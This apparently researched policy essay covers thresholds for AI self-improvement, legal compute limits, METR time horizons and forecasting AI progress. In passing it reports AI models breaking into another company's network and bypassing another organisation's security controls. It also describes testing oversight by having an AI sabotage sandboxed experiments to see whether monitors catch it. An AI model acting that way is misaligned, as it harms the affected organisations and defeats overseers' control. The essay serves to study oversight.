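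These percentages cover only work that researchers chose to give to agents, which may be easier than the rest of their work. If researchers give better agents harder tasks, the success rate could stay flat while the agents improve. For the similar estimates in its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If many of those tasks were failures, the true rates would be lower.

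### Which threshold the figures bear on

The measurements are mainly evidence about High, because that level concerns how much an assistant helps. Agent-days measure running time, not output, so more than three agent-days for each human day doesn't necessarily mean that every researcher already has three assistants. An agent can spend a whole night on an experiment that a person would have stopped after ten minutes.

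The success rates suggest that the agents still fall short of a good mid-career engineer, who should manage much more than a quarter of the serving-code tasks. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed at least one human intervention. But the threshold concerns total impact rather than performance on each task, so a fast, cheap assistant that often fails could still be worth as much as an engineer if researchers notice its failures quickly. The public evidence makes it plausible that the agents meet the High threshold, but doesn't establish that they do.

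The figures are much further from the Critical threshold. Suppose a research project consists of four tasks of two to four hours each, and an agent must complete all of them unaided. If it succeeds at each task 46 percent of the time and failures are independent, it would finish only about 4 percent of such projects. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output, and people still set the company's research priorities.

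OpenAI's September report does not match its figures to either self-improvement level. The "research intern" is a company goal rather than a safety threshold, so reaching it required no new safeguard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published five days earlier, rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, but for cybersecurity. OpenAI evidently considers its models below Critical for self-improvement, since Lehane wrote that fully autonomous RSI was not happening. It is less clear from these accounts whether OpenAI considers Astra High for self-improvement, and on what grounds.

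OpenAI's goal for 2028 could bring it close to its Critical threshold. An automated AI researcher working under human supervision would not have to be superhuman, but OpenAI has not explained how it would distinguish a very good one from one that meets the Critical definition. The company would need to have specified Critical safeguards by then, or stop development just as it reached its goal.

Astra's cybersecurity rating gives some idea of how a Critical rating works in practice. On 7 August, preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical led OpenAI to restrict the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the reduction. This shift may be acceptable when the danger comes from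 one model's hacking ability. A similar restriction would do less to address the risk from self-improvement, because the concern there is the pace of the whole research programme.

### Indicators that would tell the levels apart

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. It recommends using several together because none is perfect.

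A controlled comparison of people working alone, AI working alone and people working with AI would help most with the thresholds based on human roles. If people with AI do far better than people without it, the AI is a valuable assistant, as the High threshold requires. If AI alone does as well as people with AI, human researchers add nothing on those tasks, which is evidence of automation. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled participants and matching sets of tasks, and they provide little evidence about work the tasks don't cover.

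For the ratio thresholds, Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how much less computing power developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. This separates gains due to better methods from gains due to bigger training runs, but it doesn't show whether AI or people found the better methods.

Company records could show whether AI is automating research. If AI were replacing researchers, headcount might fall, compute might make up a growing share of research spending, and more of that compute might go to running AI systems internally. Outsiders can estimate headcount and compute use from public sources. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect more sensitive figures in confidence, including the share of spending that goes to compute. That share could also rise because chips became more expensive, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

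Several other metrics measure oversight, which neither company includes in its definitions of acceleration and automation. The omission is notable because OpenAI justifies its Critical level by the risk that research will outrun its ability to oversee it. A company could test its oversight directly by instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sandbox and counting how often the company's monitors notice. It could also re-examine AI-generated code and analyses, count the defects that went unnoticed, and compare the results for different amounts of human review. Chan and colleagues rate this second method as the most laborious of their oversight metrics. OpenAI's November report has sections on agent use, researchers' time, staff opinions and research output, but none on errors that reviewers missed.

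## Compute limits in law: exact lines on a stand-in measure

Lawmakers in the EU and California wanted limits that left less room for argument than the developers' own thresholds, so they wrote numerical thresholds for training compute into law. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Counting operations

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. For a typical language model, developers estimate the total with a simple formula:

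operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training process corrects the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take just over the European Union's line of 10^25.

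A company can do this calculation before training starts, because it has to choose the model's size and reserve the chips in advance. An auditor can also check the answer against the hardware. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and 290 days to reach 10^26. Capability tests, by contrast, can't be run until there is a model to test, and evaluators may disagree about what the results mean.

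### What crossing the line triggers

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy through President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. As Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, companies had to tell the government about plans to train models above that threshold, explain how they would reduce the risks, and share the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The order did not require any specific test. The government revoked it in January 2025, but California used the same figure in SB 53 later that year. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois among the states that have since enacted frontier AI laws.

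| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | Similar to California's, with less time to report incidents; due to apply from January 2027 |
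| How the line can move | The Commission can change it without a new act | A state agency recommends changes every year, and the legislature decides | The figure is in the statute |

The European line creates only a presumption of "systemic risk". A company whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk after considering factors such as benchmark results and number of users. California's line is fixed, so a model that used slightly less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, whatever it can do.

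Even an exact compute limit needs a rule about what to count. California's law includes the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The EU Act's preamble also includes the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A developer that uses a large model to generate training data for a smaller one could therefore get different totals under the EU and California rules.

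### How the line loses its meaning

California's agency must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Four weeks before the deadline, Anthropic's chief science officer gave the agency a strong reason to reconsider the line. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high.

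Anthropic once expected its models to exceed the threshold. According to a March 2025 note by Willison (2025), the company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a clarification that the disclosed figure includes training after the initial stage. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, may still have exceeded 10^26. If one did, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer in California and needs a safety framework. But SB 53 requires a public report only for each new *frontier* model, so it would not require one for a smaller Claude model, even if that model advanced the frontier. Anthropic publishes system cards voluntarily, though a more secretive company could publish nothing.

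Better algorithms will keep weakening the line. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a given model with about a sixth of the compute after one year and a thirty-sixth after two. The table applies this rate to a model that needs exactly 10^26 operations today, along with the threefold rate that Cunningham and colleagues assumed and the tenfold estimate they cited.

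| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for equal ability after one year | After two years | Time until it falls to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |

At the sixfold rate, in a little over a year developers could match a model that only just crosses California's line today while staying below the European line. The 10^26 figure is already three years old. If the sixfold rate held throughout that time, a developer could now match a 10^26 model from late 2023 with about 5 × 10^23 operations, less than a two-hundredth of the original compute. These estimates are rough because efficiency gains vary with model size and task.

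Whether lawmakers should therefore lower the threshold depends on its purpose. To cover every model above a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as algorithms improve, by a factor of six a year on this estimate. If it is meant to cover only the leading companies, it should follow the size of their training runs, which may be rising. Lawmakers have to choose between these purposes because no single number can serve both for long.

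The two aims conflicted in Congress this autumn. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported on a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would classify models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would eventually cover much smaller companies. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said on 30 November that leading models used roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

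Kaplan's disclosure came four days later and weakens that comparison. A threshold of 10^27 operations would have missed most of the year's Claude models. But Sacks has a point about small companies, because many more of them will be able to afford 10^25 operations as chips get cheaper. A threshold low enough to cover an efficient frontier model will also cover many inefficient models far from the frontier.

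Better algorithms also make international agreements harder to enforce. backslashN points out that many proposals depend on monitoring the computing clusters large enough to train dangerous models. The cluster of 10,000 chips described above takes 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains, it could train an equally capable model in about eight days. A cluster of a few hundred chips could do so within a year, so inspectors would have far more sites to find.

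### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute lines as an initial filter that identifies models that deserve closer scrutiny but does not decide what safeguards they need. On this view, an imperfect proxy is acceptable because if a harmless model crosses the line, its developer only has to write some reports. The same proxy would be a bad basis for banning models.

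The defence suits SB 53 fairly well. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Companies disclose how they manage risk, and public bodies check their claims. The report still treats which companies to cover as an open question. Missed models are a much bigger problem for a filter than false alarms, and Kaplan's figures concern missed models. The EU Act is less likely to miss models because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it.

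Counting effective compute instead of raw compute would slow the decay, and Hastings-Woodhouse considers it a better proxy for capability. If algorithms have become 36 times as efficient since the baseline year, a run of 10^25 operations counts as 3.6 × 10^26. But somebody has to estimate the efficiency gain, and the estimates in the table above differ so widely that, over two years, the same run could count as anything from 9 × 10^25 to 10^27. This brings back the disputes that a compute line was supposed to avoid.

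Another option is to regulate the developer instead of the model. SB 53 does this in part through its revenue test, but only for companies that have also crossed the compute line. A test based solely on annual spending on AI research would keep covering a large company however efficient its training became. It would also cover models that the company uses internally and never releases, which matters if AI is speeding up research inside the company. But it would miss a small company with an unusually good idea, and accountants would have to decide which spending counts as AI research.

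OpenAI wants federal rules based on capability. Lehane proposes common testing requirements for the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and exemptions for start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. Capability tests are a much more direct measure of danger than compute. But regulators can't run every test on every model, so they would first need a simple way to decide whom to test, and "well-resourced" implies a threshold for compute or spending.

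Anthropic's draft bill apparently combined a compute line with a second trigger based on harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Before a release, these figures apply to a forecast of harm, which makes them less exact than a compute line such as 10^26. Two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model threatens 40 people or 400. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

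### Red lines for self-improvement

None of the three compute thresholds refers to AI that improves AI. Ziosi calls recursive self-improvement a new challenge that California will have to respond to. Several groups have proposed rules that address it more directly.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". One example in its supporting material is a ban on AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The deadline is exact, but "significantly" leaves the same gap as in company policies. The authorisation condition is easier to check because it depends only on whether someone approved the process. But a company could satisfy it by having a manager approve a fully automated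 research programme.

By September 2026, OpenAI was still asking for shared limits. Lehane called on governments to develop common measures of progress towards RSI and "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". He wrote that safety should take priority if companies could not meet certain bars without slowing the growth of capabilities. He gave no measure, figure or date for any of the bars, so somebody else would have to set them.

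He was far more precise about security breaches. OpenAI wants the law to require prompt written notice to the victim if a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security controls without permission and accesses, alters or destroys that organisation's protected systems or confidential information. A lawyer could apply most of that wording today. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) links OpenAI's request for stronger rules to the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in gave OpenAI a concrete event to describe, whereas there has been no such event for full RSI yet.

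*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, suggests that governments should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. The figure could refer to tasks, working hours or spending, and these might cross 50 percent years apart. This ambiguity matters less than it would in a law, because the only response is to reconsider a plan. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, along with measures of oversight and computing power allocation. Regular figures like these could make RAND's trigger usable if other companies counted in the same way.

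### A limit on prediction error

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made the most developed proposal for a new line. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and loss are the same quantity.

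Loss has a major advantage over compute as a basis for limits because it reflects improvements in algorithms. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a sixth of the operations, the developer could reach that loss while staying under a compute limit set for the old algorithm.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" as log-perplexity enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 50 percent, and moving to 0.68 raises this by only one percentage point. Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear. He proposes that developers commit to stopping at common limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as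 a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He gives a precise window but has not set the limit or defined the milestone for lifting it.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. The company that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while the one that divides it into 1,625 has a loss of 0.56 and appears to have passed the limit long ago. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, provided that both companies used the same test passages.

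Developers could also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a loss limit would be good, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

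Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He shares the aim of avoiding RSI without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve scientific problems and write code. An automated AI researcher needs those skills, so a company could stop at the agreed loss and still make its models better at AI research through reinforcement learning.

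## Whether gradual measures make forecasts better

Forecasters who track a gradual measure can correct their forecasts as new data arrive. A question such as "Will AGI arrive by 2030?" gets only one yes or no answer, which may depend on how the question was worded.

Forecasts can depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some gap makes sense, because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But different phrasings of the same definition also shifted answers by 10 to 15 years.

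Public forecasting sites try to prevent this with resolution criteria, the conditions under which a question closes with a "yes". Metaculus, one of the largest, has separate criteria for "weak" and "strong" AGI. Forecasters there once expected AGI in about 50 years, but by 2025 they expected it in about five, even under criteria that include robotics. The field lacks resolved forecasts, according to Sarma and colleagues, so there is almost no record of how accurate these changing estimates are. Detailed criteria can also fail to match what people care about. A question that requires a capable robot could stay open for years after AI had automated most office work.

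### METR's time horizon

The best-known gradual measure of AI ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. It has roughly this form:

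P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. H is the time horizon, the task length at which P is one half, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 0.5, a model with a horizon of 16 hours reaches 80 percent success only on tasks of an hour or less. Real models can be close to this. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours for 50 percent success and one hour for 80 percent.

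A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average over tasks, some of which the AI solves much more reliably than others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of around that length, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest.

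Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR introduced the measure. They put the horizon of the best models of March 2025 at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

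Doubling every 3.6 months is the same as growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, had already estimated tenfold annual growth, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's figures had not shown a slowdown by November.

### How far the definition moves the date

Suppose two forecasters accept METR's trend but disagree about AGI. One thinks it arrives when AI can do tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, and the other sets the bar at one working year, or 2,000 hours. If the trend holds, the wait in months is:

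3.6 × log₂(target ÷ 27)

The first forecaster expects AGI in about 9.5 months, in September 2027, and the second in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. They agree on every fact about AI progress, and their forecasts differ by about a year only because they define AGI differently. If the doubling time were still seven months, their forecasts would differ by more than two years, so the choice of definition changes the date less when progress is fast.

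The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Wait for one-month tasks | Wait for one-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| Doubling every seven months | 18 months | 43 months |
| True horizon 2.3 times longer | 5 months | 18 months |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter | 14 months | 27 months |
| 80 percent success required, with a horizon 14 times shorter | 23 months | 36 months |

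The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference in speed between two people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore much better established than any individual model's time horizon.

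METR (2026) warns that its time-horizon estimates are uncertain. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to over 20.

The last row of the table matters most for anyone who wants to rely on AI rather than just measure it. Requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent delays the date by more than requiring one-year tasks instead of one-month tasks. Two people could therefore agree on "one-month tasks" and still mean very different events, because they assume different success rates.

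### Who was wrong, and by how much

Forecasters have had gradual measures for several years, and most still underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but also predicted slower progress than occurred.

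| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32 percent by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, for programming | 23 percent by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
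| Work tasks done with AI help | 4 percent by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |

Todd says that company leaders were too optimistic, but "only a little", because things they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. That seems generous, since a six-month forecast for something that takes 18 is wrong by a factor of three. He also chose which forecasts to compare and was scoring himself. But several misses are so large that a different selection would probably not reverse the overall result.

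He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misjudged the scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. Both mistakes were clear from the data by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

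Forecasters had no such chance to learn from a question about a single event. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof of one Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, even though he was watching FrontierMath scores climb. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and FrontierMath, though accurate, didn't measure the size of that gap.

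Changing the measure can also make it hard to say whether a forecast was right. Early in 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Opus 4.6 then came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains why she thought her forecast was already too low. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

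METR's November figure of 27 hours is very close to the forecast she abandoned, but METR had switched to harder tasks. If the horizon had grown tenfold a year from 12 hours in February, it would have passed 70 hours by late November. Her original forecast therefore looks accurate for the new tasks but may have been far too low for the old ones. Nobody can check the second claim, because the old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

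### Forecasting events with gradual evidence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines the two approaches. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a single year. The scenario included many numerical predictions, so the group could grade it long before any of the dramatic events were due. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. The 65 percent figure came from averaging categories of predictions, while averaging the individual predictions had given 75 percent from the start.

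The group still forecasts discrete milestones. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to face that choice, so forecasters can't expect to observe the milestone directly and have to decide which measurable level corresponds to it.

The level of capability that a forecaster thinks a milestone requires can change. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one year. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. He may well have been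 right to make it, but a reader who saw only the new date could easily have attributed the whole shift to faster progress.

By August, the group was unsure whether *any* time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added AI revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, as further measures. All three measures gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring.

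In the simplest uplift forecast, the date depends far more on today's uplift, which nobody knows well, than on the exact definition of the milestone. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 (programmers worked twice as fast), that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that the milestone required an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. If the milestone required an uplift of 32 instead, it would arrive less than four months later. But if today's uplift were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the milestone would arrive in September 2027, and if it were 1.04, Kokotajlo's lower bound, the milestone would arrive in spring 2030.

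Shared definitions and data didn't produce agreement either. The three authors' median dates for the Automated Coder ran from November 2027 to January 2030.

In November the group changed its mind sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by November.

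All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The most bullish of them previously gave even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028.

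| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speedup per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
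| Staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree on the approximate date, but they are not independent, since several draw on the same company's progress or its staff's opinions. METR's estimate, the main piece of evidence, is also very uncertain and could easily change again. METR's speed in finding and publishing its own error supports using gradual evidence, but its failure to predict the speedup shows the risk of relying on a fitted curve.

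### What a smooth curve can hide

Measures saturate as models near the top of the scale. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. A month later, METR added a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Todd had estimated a horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, although the longest task in the set took 30 hours.

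Longer tasks solve this for a while, but someone has to time people doing them. Timing one person on a 2,000-hour task would take a working year, and the horizon would grow tenfold in that time if the trend held. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that human completion time is getting hard to measure and probably can't explain a task's difficulty on its own. It suggests tracking several features of each task, including the combined cost of the people and AI needed to complete it.

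Equal steps on a scale may also not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. Scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, which we need to know to tell whether progress is accelerating.

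This is a serious problem for claims about the shape of a curve. It matters less for forecasts of the score itself, since people can predict when a model will reach a 167-hour horizon without knowing how much capability an extra hour represents.

The largest gap may be between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America also reports that Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was unsurprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but thinks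 a fuller understanding will take much more work.

Time horizons also look shorter in company data than in METR's. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks lasting two to four hours in October, which suggests that their 50 percent horizon on real research work is only two or three hours. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

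METR would expect a gap, because its tasks are self-contained and real work depends on context that a newcomer lacks. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would follow the benchmark about 18 months later. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay between the benchmark and real work will not be constant.

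A smooth index can also hide the point at which a new effect begins. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes fewer than 1 percent of such projects. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent, it finishes 90 percent. Accuracy per step would rise only gently on a chart, even as the system went from useless to valuable for anyone paying for finished projects. For some abilities, the effect starts even earlier. Lewis points out that a model able to make scientific breakthroughs would be transformative at *any* success rate, so the first success matters more than later gains in reliability.

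### Choosing between a scale and an event

Forecasters need a scale to answer questions about pace, such as whether AI progress has sped up, how long a trend has lasted and when a model will reach a given score. They can check and revise their answers within months, and a forecast of "AGI by 2030" is a poor substitute for any of those answers.

Questions about consequences usually have to be about events. No value of the time horizon corresponds to an AI system breaking into another company's network, as OpenAI's models did in July, or to a company training a successor without human help. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, though they badly underestimated test scores. People can therefore forecast a score well and its effects badly, or the reverse.

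When a decision depends on placing an event on a scale, the details of the measurement matter. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revisit long-timeline assumptions when AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own. If "multiweek" means 80 working hours, METR's trend reaches that point in under six months at 50 percent success, but in about 19 months at 80 percent success if the gap between the 50 and 80 percent time horizons is as wide as it was for Opus 4.6. To be usable, this trigger would have to specify a success rate, a set of tasks, and a replacement set in case those tasks become too easy.

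Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask conditional questions. A government that knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, so a government considering a slowdown would need a second forecast that is conditional on one.

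## Whether gradual definitions weaken tripwires

A deliberate slowdown needs a trigger, and gradual definitions may leave the people responsible for it with no obvious moment to act. This could happen in several ways, some much better documented than others.

### Small steps

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, starts with two claims that are hard to deny. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. But applying the second claim 9,999 times implies that a single grain is a heap.

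In safety policy, the paradox applies more to decisions than to words. Suppose a company believes it was right to go ahead with its last model, and that each new model differs too little from the last to justify stopping. It will then keep going ahead with new models, no matter how dangerous they become, without anyone making an obviously reckless choice.

A numerical threshold blocks the argument that no single small step matters. If the threshold is a doubled rate of progress, the step from 1.99 to 2.01 times the earlier rate matters because the company said in advance that it would. The argument still applies when the threshold is a word like "significant", or when nobody has chosen a number.

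The gradual loss of human code review fits this pattern best. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that by September AI was making 91.3 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind. Only 11.9 percent of requests to merge code were "fully autonomous", meaning they involved fewer than three rounds of human instruction. That share could rise by a point a month with no obvious place to stop. But no company has publicly dismissed such a step as too small to matter, so the claim that companies will do so is a conjecture.

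### A moving comparison

Each step looks smallest to someone who compares a new model only with the previous one. Jackson and colleagues found that many safety frameworks use existing AI models as their baseline. This problem is therefore better documented than the others, although nobody has shown that it changed a decision. Google DeepMind's threshold compares progress with unspecified "historical rates", which allows the same mistake.

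People's standards can move too. A manager who would have refused in 2024 to ship code that no person had read may have accepted a series of small exceptions by 2026. The manager will then judge the next exception by 2026 standards, even though they might have rejected the whole sequence if it had been proposed in 2024.

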